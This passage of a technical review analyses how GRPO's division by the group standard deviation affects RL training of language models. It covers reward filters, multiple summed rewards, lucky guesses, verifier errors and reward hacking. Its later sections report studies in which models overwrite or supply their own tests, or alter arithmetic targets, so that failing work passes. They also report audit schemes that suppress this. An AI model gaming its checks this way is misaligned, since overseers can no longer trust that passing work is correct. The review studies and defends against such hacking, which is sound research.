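Developers often try to remove uninformative groups before the update, as the DAPO team did with dynamic sampling. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, shows how a bonus or penalty can let such groups through. DAPO's own filter looks only at correctness, but the training library verl lets developers filter on other quantities, including the total score. If that score includes a length penalty, failed answers of different lengths have different scores, so a group in which every answer failed passes the filter. Yu calls the resulting advantages phantom advantages because every answer in the group was wrong.

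Yu used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.3 in proportion to length. Among wrong answers, the shortest therefore scored best. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems in groups of five, and started at an accuracy of about 0.715. After 40 training steps, the averages over four runs were:

- 0.080 with no filter
- 0.040 with a filter on the total score
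- 0.754 with a filter on correctness

In the first two cases, the final answers had shrunk to between about 3 and 18 tokens. Yu illustrates why with an all-fail group whose rewards range from −0.30 to −0.05. Their standard deviation is about 0.09, so dividing by it gives advantages of up to about 1.4 in either direction. Without the division, the advantages would reach only 0.12, about a sixth of the 0.7 typical of a group with both right and wrong answers.

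Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse in Yu's runs, even without a correctness filter. Final accuracy was 0.718 with no filter and 0.747 with the filter on total score. On harder problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0 in both conditions with the division. Without it, the model scored 0.675 with no filter and 0.639 with the filter. Each of these results comes from a single run. They agree with Wang's ablation, although Yu's runs used a different task and ordinary rollout-level normalization, so this kind of failure doesn't require pooling over steps.

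Enlargement alone did not cause a collapse, however. In single runs, Yu tested a reversed penalty that scored longer wrong answers higher and, separately, a reward for wrong answers that used the expected format. Accuracy stayed between 0.736 and 0.769 throughout. A policy can follow either incentive and still solve the problem, whereas cutting an answer to a few tokens removes the solution. Task difficulty also matters. When Yu gave the school problems to the 7-billion-parameter model, at most one group in 32 was all-fail, so the penalty had almost nothing to act on.

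### When one reward drowns out another

The division can also receive the blame for a problem that comes from adding rewards together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, study training with several rewards, which developers usually sum before computing the advantage. In the large-group limit, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward j and the final advantage is

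$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_j, A) = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ that of the sum. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the second almost entirely decides which rollouts training reinforces.

In one experiment, small models were trained to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. With GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model earned a readability score of 0.99 by replying in simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words.

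Dividing the sum by σ does not cause this imbalance within a group, because it scales all the advantages equally and leaves every correlation unchanged. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, showed a milder form of the same problem, with readability at 0.77 and accuracy at 0.63. The division may have made the imbalance worse by changing the weights of different prompts, but removing it doesn't stop one reward from dominating the sum.

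The remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose uses more division. MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{R_j(y_i) - \mathrm{mean}(R_j)}{\mathrm{std}(R_j)}.$$

With K uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards. The Llama model then improved slightly on both scores. An independent language-model judge preferred its translations to the original model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% after GRPO and 42.6% after Dr. GRPO.

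### A case where removing the division failed

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence against simply dropping the division by the standard deviation. The team, at NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. One reward, between −3 and 3, measured whether the model chose the right tool and arguments. The other was 1 if the output followed a required format and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model got the format right 4.7% of the time. The averages over five runs were as follows.

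| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model learned to choose tools about as well but never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the reward scales suggest more specifically that the format signal was too small relative to the tool-use signal. If one rollout in a group of four follows the format and the four are otherwise equal, its centred advantage is 0.75. If one rollout earns 3 for tool use while the others earn −3, its centred advantage is 4.5. The division gives both rollouts an advantage of 1.73, which makes the format signal six times stronger relative to the tool-use signal. The training curves fit this explanation, since without the division the tool-use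 reward rose higher than under ordinary GRPO while the format reward never rose. However, the settings came from a recipe for GRPO with the division, so a different learning rate might have changed the result.

The enlarged difference was useful here because the small reward measured something the developers wanted. As with the prediction bonus, dividing by the standard deviation gave a small reward full weight in groups where the main reward did not vary, so a run's outcome depends heavily on what the small reward encourages.

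Like MO-GRPO, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) starts by normalizing each reward within the group, multiplying the results by any chosen weights and adding them. It then normalizes the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the update. This last step doesn't change the prompts' relative weights.

Liu, Dong and colleagues argue for normalizing each reward separately, using an example with two rollouts and two 0-or-1 rewards. If one rollout earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second rollout earns both, GRPO gives the same advantages, though the difference in total reward is twice as large. GDPO's first step gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. This step reflects how many rewards a rollout earned but still discards the size of each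 one, so before any weighting, a bonus of 0.01 counts as much as a bonus of 1.

### Why separate normalization is not a full cure

That remaining loss of scale can lower performance. When Wang normalized the prediction bonus separately and limited its contribution with the coefficient λ, the policy did not collapse, but it scored 27.9% in the final test, below the baseline of 42.9%. A second run scored 32.1%.

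In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and an equal one for using fewer than 200 tokens, and its performance collapsed. With only the correctness reward, the model solved 48% of held-out problems within four attempts. Adding the brevity reward lowered this to 14% under GRPO, 15% under MO-GRPO and 17% without the division by the standard deviation. The answers shrank to a bare guess of about nine tokens, or 29 without the division. Dropping the division could hardly have helped, because the summed reward itself favoured guessing. A short guess earned the brevity reward every time, and the right answer was much harder to produce.

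Dividing by the standard deviation can prevent a lower weight on the second reward from solving that problem. When no rollout in a group is correct, a bonus of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a bonus of 1. In another experiment, Li, Woo and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and deliberately added a flaw to the grader, a reward of 0.1 for any negative final answer. The original model gave negative answers 0.7% of the time. After training, nearly all its answers were negative and only 2 to 3% were correct.

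This policy received a weighted reward of about 0.12 per answer. A model trained on correctness alone was right 31% of the time, which would have given it a reward of about 0.28 under the same weighting. Training therefore ended at a policy with less than half the weighted reward of one the model could have learned. It is uncertain how much dividing by the standard deviation contributed, because plain gradient ascent can also get stuck at an inferior policy, and the main comparison removes the division only at equal weights. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the same weights as this policy did not collapse.

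Liu, Dong and colleagues also found reward weights unreliable when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The cancellation can explain part of this for GRPO, but halving the weight also had little effect in GDPO, which applies weights after the group normalization, so they do not cancel. The researchers point to the difference in difficulty, since the model could learn to shorten its answers much faster than it could learn to solve the problems.

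Both teams got better results by giving the second reward only for correct answers. Under that rule, all wrong answers score the same, so a group with no correct answers again provides no training signal. In the brevity experiment, Li, Woo and colleagues kept dividing by the standard deviation and reached a 45% success rate within four attempts, close to the 48% from correctness-only training, with answers a third shorter.

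## Lucky guesses and answers wrongly marked correct

Even when no rollout in a group properly solves the problem, one can still be marked correct because it guessed the answer or the verifier made an error. GRPO gives that rollout the same advantage it would give a real solution. Whether this harms training depends on how likely a lone success is to be genuine, which varies with the type of question and the quality of the verifier.

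### Skill and luck in the success rate

Wang and colleagues, who call the weight on guessed answers the spurious advantage, split a prompt's success rate into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g.$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that the policy reaches the right answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the probability that it gets it some other way when reasoning fails. The share of successes that come from reasoning is $p_r/p$.

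A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so sixteen guessed rollouts produce four hits on average. A group with a single hit has done worse than that, yet the hit gets an advantage of 3.87. Reasoning accounts for 17% of the weight at $p_r = 0.05$ but 57% at $p_r = 0.25$, so Wang and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that its share is small whenever $p_r$ is comparable to 1/4 or lower.

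Lone hits are also uncommon on such questions. If all sixteen rollouts guess, about 5% of groups contain exactly one hit, and a lucky guess gets an average advantage of about 1.6. Lone hits are more common when each guess is less likely to be correct. If the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10 and the policy guesses uniformly among the 21 possibilities, 37% of groups of sixteen contain exactly one hit.

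The number of successes in a group is evidence of whether the policy can reason about the prompt or only guess, even though for a given prompt a lone success is no more likely to be a guess than any other success. Suppose the policy can only guess on half of its four-option questions and reasons correctly half the time on the rest. A lone success is then almost certainly a guess on a question from the first half, while in a group with eight successes, about 68% of them come from reasoning. On these questions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the largest weight to the successes most likely to be guesses. The large weight is useful when the answer is almost impossible to guess, because a lone success is then probably a rare piece of good reasoning.

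Most mathematics problems lie between these cases. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to 7,399 problems from the MATH training set by form and found that 56% belonged to categories they consider guessable, such as small integers and simple fractions. But they estimate that the average chance of guessing right over the whole set is about 1.5%. They also state that picking at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%. That figure must be the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten, so a random pick would score about 2%.

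A large weight on lucky guesses doesn't necessarily teach a policy to guess. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if every rollout guesses, training gives no net reinforcement to what they have in common. It reinforces only what distinguishes the lucky rollout, which is the right answer to that question plus accidents of wording. If some rollouts guess and others reason, the method that succeeds more often gets the higher average advantage, with or without dividing by the standard deviation. Guessing therefore gains on reasoning only where it succeeds more often, and there the reward itself favours it. The division mostly adds noise, by giving more influence to groups in which one accidental success determines the direction of the update.

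### The SignBalance experiments

Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, SignBalance, which gives every success an advantage of 1 and every failure an advantage of $-k/(G-k)$, so the advantages in a mixed group still add up to zero. For a group of sixteen, the three rules give the following advantages for a success and a failure.

| Successes k | GRPO | Centred advantage | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
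| 1 | 3.87 / −0.26 | 0.94 / −0.06 | 1 / −0.07 |
| 8 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 / −3.87 | 0.06 / −0.94 | 1 / −15 |

SignBalance removes the extra weight on a lone success but puts a much larger extra weight on a lone failure. Its prompt multiplier is $k/G$, which rises with the success rate, so in large groups the difficulty weight is $1/(1-p)$. A gain at p = 0.95 then counts about nineteen times as much as a gain at p = 0.05, whereas GRPO weights the two equally. Under the pseudocode, every rollout in an all-success group also gets an advantage of 1, where GRPO would give it 0. If SignBalance scores better, the cause could therefore be how it treats easy prompts rather than lucky guesses.

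In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 MATH problems for up to 1,000 steps, with sixteen rollouts per problem. They tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks, four of which they classify as having a small set of possible answers. The second column below shows the average score on those four.

| Method | All eight benchmarks | Four with few possible answers |
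|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.02 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 34.24 | 38.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 34.23 | 38.6 |
| RLOO | 34.75 | 39.5 |
| DAPO | 36.27 | 42.8 |
| SignBalance | 36.61 | 43.1 |

The division by the standard deviation is probably not the main cause of the gap between GRPO and SignBalance. Dr. GRPO omits the division and scored the same as GRPO, even on the benchmarks where guessing should matter most. DAPO keeps it and came within 0.34 points of SignBalance.

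Comparing RLOO with Dr. GRPO gives an idea of the noise. RLOO's advantages are Dr. GRPO's multiplied by 16/15, and Wang and colleagues state that the methods differed only in how they computed advantages. The two should therefore have trained almost identically, but their averages differ by half a point.

Much of SignBalance's lead also depends on very few questions. The paper does not give the sizes of the test sets, but its percentages fit 64 questions for SAT-Math, 83 for AMC and 254 for AQuA. SignBalance would then have answered 46 SAT-Math questions correctly against GRPO's 42, 9 AMC questions against 5, and 90 AQuA questions against 75. The eight extra correct answers on SAT-Math and AMC account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points between the two models' averages. If the two models' results are independent samples, each of the three gaps is between 0.8 and 1.4 standard errors.

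Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs, and they chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the same eight benchmarks. This selection favours methods whose scores fluctuate. On three of the four benchmarks with few possible answers, the standard deviation of GRPO's accuracy across checkpoints averaged 2.7 points. SignBalance stayed ahead on those three for most of training, so its lead probably didn't come from one lucky checkpoint, but it could still have come from a lucky run.

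They also tested intermediate versions of the method. One, which gave every success +1 and every failure −1, averaged 35.09. Fixing the weight of a success produced about a third of the gain over GRPO, and rescaling the failures produced the rest. Another version normalized successes and failures separately. With 0-or-1 rewards, that rule should set every advantage to zero, since all successes have the same reward and so do all failures. Yet the trained model scored 55.8 on MATH-500, up from 48.4 before training, so the code must have differed from the published formula.

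The training data also weakens the lucky-guess explanation. Only 46 of the 7,399 problems were multiple choice, so the policy had few chances to learn from guessed letters. Wang and colleagues show two test questions on which the GRPO-trained model derives the right answer and then picks the wrong letter. They attribute this to reinforced guessing, but a small model that had hardly trained on lettered options might make the same mistake.

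With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.78 and GRPO 42.80. SignBalance scored higher on all eight benchmarks. Its lead was 0.7 or 0.8 points on each of the four that the researchers elsewhere class as free-form, where their theory predicts little difference. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.80 on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.44 for the best of six published systems, but those systems differ from it in more than the advantage formula. The experiments suggest that SignBalance may be a good training rule for small models, but they give almost no support to the claim that GRPO's division spreads lucky guesses.

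### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

The outcome that the policy has to predict can also depend on luck. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to give the probability of a yes-or-no event. They rewarded the models with the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so the best policy is to report the true probability.

The first experiment used a minimal policy that chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each of twenty categories of event. In the second, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The reference answers came from a laboratory screen. Each group had four rollouts.

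The researchers measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted events happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. They also measured how well the predictions ranked events that happened above events that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

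| | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated events: calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Simulated events: ranking | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Simulated events: accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gene experiment: calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Gene experiment: ranking | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gene experiment: accuracy | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In the simulation, GRPO drove every prediction to 0.99 if the event was more likely than not and to 0.01 otherwise. Removing only the division by the standard deviation made the predictions well calibrated. It barely changed accuracy, which depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls. RLOO and PPO also gave well-calibrated predictions, and changing the clipping threshold made almost no difference.

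The overconfidence arises because the trainer scores all predictions in a group against the same observed outcome. Let p now be the true probability of the event and $\hat p$ the policy's typical prediction, with the group's predictions close together. The reward is $\log \hat p$ if the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it does not. Raising the prediction slightly therefore changes the expected reward at the rate

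$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \frac{1-p}{1-\hat p},$$

which is zero when $\hat p = p$. At a prediction of 0.9, the reward is nine times as sensitive to the prediction when the event fails to happen as when it happens. These rare, strong corrections keep the policy honest.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in strength, because the rewards in a group spread out in proportion to the same sensitivity. A prediction one standard deviation above the group's mean gets an advantage of about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it does not. Its average advantage is

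$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

This is positive for any event more likely than not, no matter how high the prediction already is, so the policy keeps raising the prediction. Bereket and Leskovec derive a more general, approximate form of the bias and confirm it by simulating advantages. They find a similar pattern when the reward is a squared error instead of a logarithm.

In the comparison on the gene data, the researchers evaluated GRPO at the training step that was best for the other methods, although GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. This weakens the comparison, since an earlier checkpoint might have been less overconfident. Even so, these experiments are much stronger evidence against the division than the SignBalance results, because the researchers removed only the division, saw a large effect in two very different settings, and could explain its direction. The division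 here takes weight away from the rarer outcome, contrary to the usual complaint about GRPO.

### One false pass in a failing group

A false pass is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose the policy never solves a prompt, and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers at random. The probability that a group of sixteen contains at least one false pass is

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.149.$$

About 15% of groups therefore produce an update when they should produce none, and 93% of those groups contain exactly one false pass, which gets the full advantage of 3.87. Averaged over all groups, this unsolved prompt has 7.6% of the influence of an evenly split prompt. Without division by the standard deviation, it would have 4.0%.

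The less often the policy really solves a prompt, the larger the share of its rewarded answers that are false passes. That share is about 8% at a true success rate of 10%, 50% at 1%, and 91% at 0.1%. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of hard prompts, which are also the prompts where a reward is most likely to be a mistake.

The harm depends on whether the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern. If it accepts wrong answers at random, the ones it accepts do not differ on average from the ones it rejects, so the updates point in random directions and largely cancel over many groups. If it always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, every such update pushes the policy in the same direction, and the policy can learn to exploit the error.

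The 1% rate is realistic for some verifiers and far too low for others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, a rule-based checker on MATH-500 accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model used as the verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. At a false-pass rate of 33.6%, about five of sixteen wrong answers would pass, each with an advantage of around 1.4. False passes therefore get extreme weight only when the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers.

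False rejections cause the opposite problem. If the policy solves a prompt every time and the checker independently rejects each correct answer with probability 10.4%, 32% of groups of sixteen contain exactly one rejected answer. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.87, even though it is correct.

### Whether errors come singly or together

The calculation assumed that verifier errors are independent, but rollouts for the same prompt often resemble one another. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. Eight answers with that correlation carry as much information about verifier error as 1.7 independent ones, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. The correlation was near zero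 for answers with units and much higher for fractions, roots and algebraic expressions.

If false passes clustered this strongly, their weights would change considerably. The results below use the earlier example with groups of sixteen. The false-pass rate still averages 1%, but it varies between prompts according to a beta distribution that gives a correlation of 0.53.

| | Independent false passes | Clustered false passes |
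|---|---|---|
| Groups with any false pass | 15% | 3% |
| Of these, groups with exactly one | 93% | 28% |
| Average false passes in these groups | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Average advantage of a false pass | 3.7 | 1.1 |

When false passes cluster, fewer groups are affected and each false pass gets less weight. But if five false passes in one group share the same mistake, the update reinforces that mistake much more clearly than it would from a single example.

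Xin's estimate does not show that real false passes cluster this way. It does not separate false passes from false rejections, and a model may answer a question wrong every time simply because the question is hard. Xin also computed the correlation from the rule-based verdicts without the human labels collected for part of the data, so it is difficult to tell the checker's mistakes from the model's failures. Gupta and Joshi also warn that shared difficulty may explain part of the result, and they list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as unexplored.

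*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that false passes occur together. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks, with eight rollouts per group. The original tests, about three per task, determined the reward, and about a hundred extra tests per task exposed wrong programs that had passed. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the errors persist on particular tasks. The share of false passes was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks that an audit before training had marked as leaky than on clean tasks. Many false passes must therefore have shared a group with others and received much less weight than a lone success would.

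Separate experiments support the idea that isolated errors do more harm than errors affecting a whole group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on Python tasks and rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. They then deliberately corrupted 10% of the results, either by reversing every test result in randomly chosen groups or by doing so for individual rollouts. The best validation scores of an 8-billion-parameter model were:

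- 0.900 with correct rewards
- 0.891 with whole groups reversed
- 0.864 with individual rollouts reversed

The first figure is an average of four runs, the second of six, and the last of only two. A 9-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, though its score with individual rollouts reversed comes from a single run.

Reversing every label in a group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so at a 10% error rate the correct updates still outnumber the reversed ones nine to one. A group in which every rollout fails still produces no update, because after the reversal every rollout passes and the advantages remain zero. If errors instead occur independently across rollouts, a failing group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one false success, and the normalization gives that success a large weight. Plesner and colleagues attribute the differences to correlated errors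 and to the normalization of each group, but they did not separate the two by training without the division by the standard deviation.

The false passes on Zhang's leaky tasks did not spread either. Over 400 training steps and five runs, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the false-pass rate was at its long-run level from the start. On new tasks, the model scored only 0.20 points lower than one trained on the stronger tests. The false-pass rate did not grow in two other small models, and in one of them it fell. Zhang inspected the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and found that nearly half were really wrong, while the rest had failed for other reasons. The wrong outputs already appeared in samples from the untrained models, which suggests that the models were making their usual mistakes and had not learned to exploit the tests.

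## Reward hacks and deceptive shortcuts

A policy can repeat a successful reward hack more reliably than a lucky guess. If tampering with the tests earns full reward on one programming problem, it will often do so on the next, so the updates from different prompts push the policy in the same direction. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight, which could therefore do the most harm when those successes are hacks.

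### The argument in steps

The case against the division rests on four claims.

1. A hack and an honest solution that earn the same reward in one group get the same advantage.
2. Where honest attempts mostly fail, the hack is a rare success, and the division gives it extra weight.
3. A hack's weight per rollout falls as the hack becomes common.
4. None of this happens unless the policy samples the hack and the verifier rewards it.

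A hack and an honest solution that pass in the same group get equal advantages, so dividing by the standard deviation can't favour the hack. Any extra growth in the hack must come from how the division weights groups relative to each other. The table shows one hack in a group of sixteen rollouts as the number of honest successes varies. The last column doubles the centred advantage so that the methods with and without the division agree when half the rollouts pass.

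| Honest successes beside the hack | Hack's advantage with the division | Centred advantage, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

When every honest attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation doubles the hack's weight, adding about 2. When nearly every honest attempt succeeds, the division also doubles the weight, but only from 0.13 to 0.26. A hack therefore gains much from the division only on prompts that the policy rarely solves.

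Dividing by the standard deviation boosts a rare honest solution to a hard prompt as much as it boosts a rare hack. The division helps hacks overall only if they make up a larger share of the rewarded rollouts on hard prompts than on easy ones. This is likely, because harder problems are harder to solve honestly, but their tests usually aren't harder to tamper with.

If honest attempts never succeed, a hack's advantage falls as more rollouts in the group use it. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore speeds up the hack's early spread most clearly, by a factor that the group size limits to about 2 here. It has no effect when half the rollouts use the hack, but it speeds up the last stage of the spread because the remaining failures are then rare and get large negative advantages.

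### Hacks that fail, disappear and return

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed what happens when a policy samples a hack that doesn't yet work. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the code that tested their programs, but they weren't prompted to. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests.

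Many rollouts rewrote the tests from the first training step, but the new tests still checked the program, and the program usually failed them. These attempts received little reward, and over about ten steps the policies largely stopped rewriting the tests. They then tried to solve the problems without changing the tests, but rarely succeeded. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that any program would pass. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had access to the tests, and Llama hacked 78.9%. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

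Wu and Tang suspected that the policies returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. They also limited how many of the 256 generated rollouts could contribute to each update as correct solutions, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Hacking took over sooner in both models when the limit was lower.

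These results support the claim that hacks spread where honest success is scarce. They don't show that dividing by the standard deviation is responsible, because all the runs did so and plain policy gradient would also reinforce a hack when there are few honest solutions to reinforce instead. The scarcity is also unusual, because the limit on correct rollouts withholds reinforcement from honest solutions that the policy did find, but not from hacks.

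### Checking the groups with the fewest passes

If uncaught hacks are reinforced most in groups where few other rollouts pass, a trainer who can carefully check only some rollouts should start with those groups. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two environments, each with a verifier that is easy to run and a stricter one. A hack is a rollout that passes the first and fails the second.

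In the programming environment, a 4-billion-parameter model could supply its own tests. One verifier ran those tests, and a stricter one ran the real tests. In the arithmetic environment, a 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the usual hack was to change the target. Training lasted 40 steps and started from policies that already hacked in about a quarter of their rollouts.

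If every rollout that doesn't pass gets the same reward, an uncaught hack in a group with k passing rollouts has the advantage

$$A_{\text{hack}} = \sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(G-k)}{G\,k}}.$$

This is the earlier formula for a success, with the sample standard deviation in the denominator. Its value is highest when few other rollouts pass.

In each batch, Li and colleagues ran the strict verifier on whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passing rollouts, until they had checked about a third of all passing rollouts. In the programming environment, the reward was 3.5 for a pass, 0.5 for a well-formed failure and −2.5 for a caught hack. These rewards are evenly spaced, so if every pass in a group is a hack and the verifier catches them all, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size.

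The table gives the share of hacks in the last ten steps of the programming runs. Each range covers three runs, and the figure without checks comes from a single run.

| How the strict verifier was used | Share of hacks |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 53% |
| On single passing rollouts chosen at random | 46–56% |
| On whole groups in random order | 36–52% |
| On whole groups, fewest passes first | 0–0.2% |

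Checking groups with low pass rates first removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps. It also took 53% as many checks as random group order, because the number of checks was a fraction of the number of passing rollouts, which fell as hacks disappeared. In the arithmetic environment, a single run with random order ended at 50% hacks, compared with 0.1% when groups with low pass rates were checked first.

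The experiment shows that the pressure towards hacking is strongest in low-pass groups, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Low-pass groups also contained more hacks per passing rollout. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of checks in these groups found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% in random groups. Centring alone gives a hack that is its group's only pass about 1.9 times the weight of a hack that is one of eight passes, and the division raises this to 3.9. Li and colleagues prove that checking low-pass groups first is the best rule of its kind even without the division, provided that every passing rollout is equally likely to be a hack.

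They also tested whether the advantages of hacks at the start of a run predict if hacking will persist. For each auditing method, they averaged those advantages over about 1,000 prompts. A positive average was expected to mean that hacking would persist, and a negative one that it would die out. This prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The size of the average was less useful for predicting how much hacking would remain. One checking rule produced a more negative average than the low-pass rule but left more hacking at the end (48% against 31%). They did not score the predictions for runs without division by the standard deviation, or compare the predictions with a simpler forecast.

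### Common hacks and attempts that cost nothing

Removing the reward for hacking did not always stop it. When Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but scored a caught hack like any other failure, the hacking rate ended at 46%. With the penalty of −2.5, the same checks reduced it to 0.04%. Without a penalty, a group whose passes are all caught hacks gives no learning signal, because all its answers get the same score, so nothing counteracts the reinforcement of uncaught hacks in other groups.

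Those other groups mattered more as hacking spread. In the runs without a penalty, the share of hacks in groups with at least twelve passes rose from about half to over 80%. By the formula above, none of those hacks had an advantage above about 0.56. Once a hack is common, many small updates can keep making it more frequent, and the large weight on lone successes matters much less.

A rollout can also contain both a hack and an honest solution. In the programming environment, a model could supply its own tests and still write a program that passed the real ones. The strict verifier accepted such rollouts, so the unnecessary tampering was rewarded along with the correct program. When the auditors checked groups in random order, between 84% and 95% of rollouts in the last ten steps supplied their own tests, including nearly all the correct rollouts.

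Li and colleagues measured how often the policy supplied its own tests on 353 held-out problems. On the third of these problems that the starting policy solved most reliably, the rate rose from 15% before training to 99% after training with random group order, although only 2% of the rollouts were hacks that failed the real tests. The habit had spread to problems where it didn't increase the reward and where dividing by the standard deviation gave each success little weight. This is probably because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the weight of a hack on prompts where it increases the reward doesn't predict where the policy will use it.

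### Runs with and without the division

Two ablations in the arithmetic environment vary the division directly. In one, Li and colleagues checked each passing rollout independently with a probability of 28% and enlarged the penalty to make up for the hacks they missed. A full audit would have lowered each hack's score by 2, from 1.2 to −0.8, so they subtracted 2/0.28, or about 7.1, from the score of each hack they caught. This kept each hack's expected reward the same as under a full audit.

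In the last ten steps, 19.1% of rollouts were hacks with the division and 0.8% without it. However, this comparison rests on one run of each kind, and the run with the division solved slightly more training problems, 43% against 39%. It also measures how the division interferes with an enlarged penalty, not how it speeds up an unpunished hack.

The other ablation kept the low-pass rule and removed the division in three runs. Hacking ended at 0.12% or less in each, and it also fell below 1% in the runs with the division. Without the division, the policies solved 4 to 11 percentage points more of the training problems but wrote longer answers. Because the audits suppress nearly all hacking, this comparison can reveal little about the division's effect on hacks. Both ablations include audits, so neither measures how fast hacks would spread without them.

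He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compared unaudited runs of image generators. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 24 images per group, to render the text requested in a prompt, and scored only the accuracy of that text. The model can increase this score while making worse pictures, so they also scored the images with models not used in training.

| | Before training | Trained with the division | Trained without it |
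|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy (the reward) | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.88 |
| Predicted human preference | 9.70 | 8.11 | 8.32 |
| Diversity of images | 21.84 | 18.15 | 19.37 |

Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented about half of the fall in the aesthetic score, a third of the fall in diversity and an eighth of the fall in predicted preference. In a second task, where the reward measured whether the right objects appeared in the right arrangement, predicted preference fell to 6.73 with the division and 6.91 without it. He et al. conclude that removing the division helps but doesn't solve the problem by itself. Also adding a small KL penalty brought predicted preference back to 9.89 in the text task, but lowered text accuracy to 0.86.

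The comparison lacks repeat runs and error estimates. Removing the division also shrinks the updates when images in a group score alike, so the model trained without it may have stayed closer to its starting point partly because it learned less in the same 600 steps. The rewards are graded rather than pass/fail, so enlarging small reward differences probably matters more here than the extra weight on lone successes.

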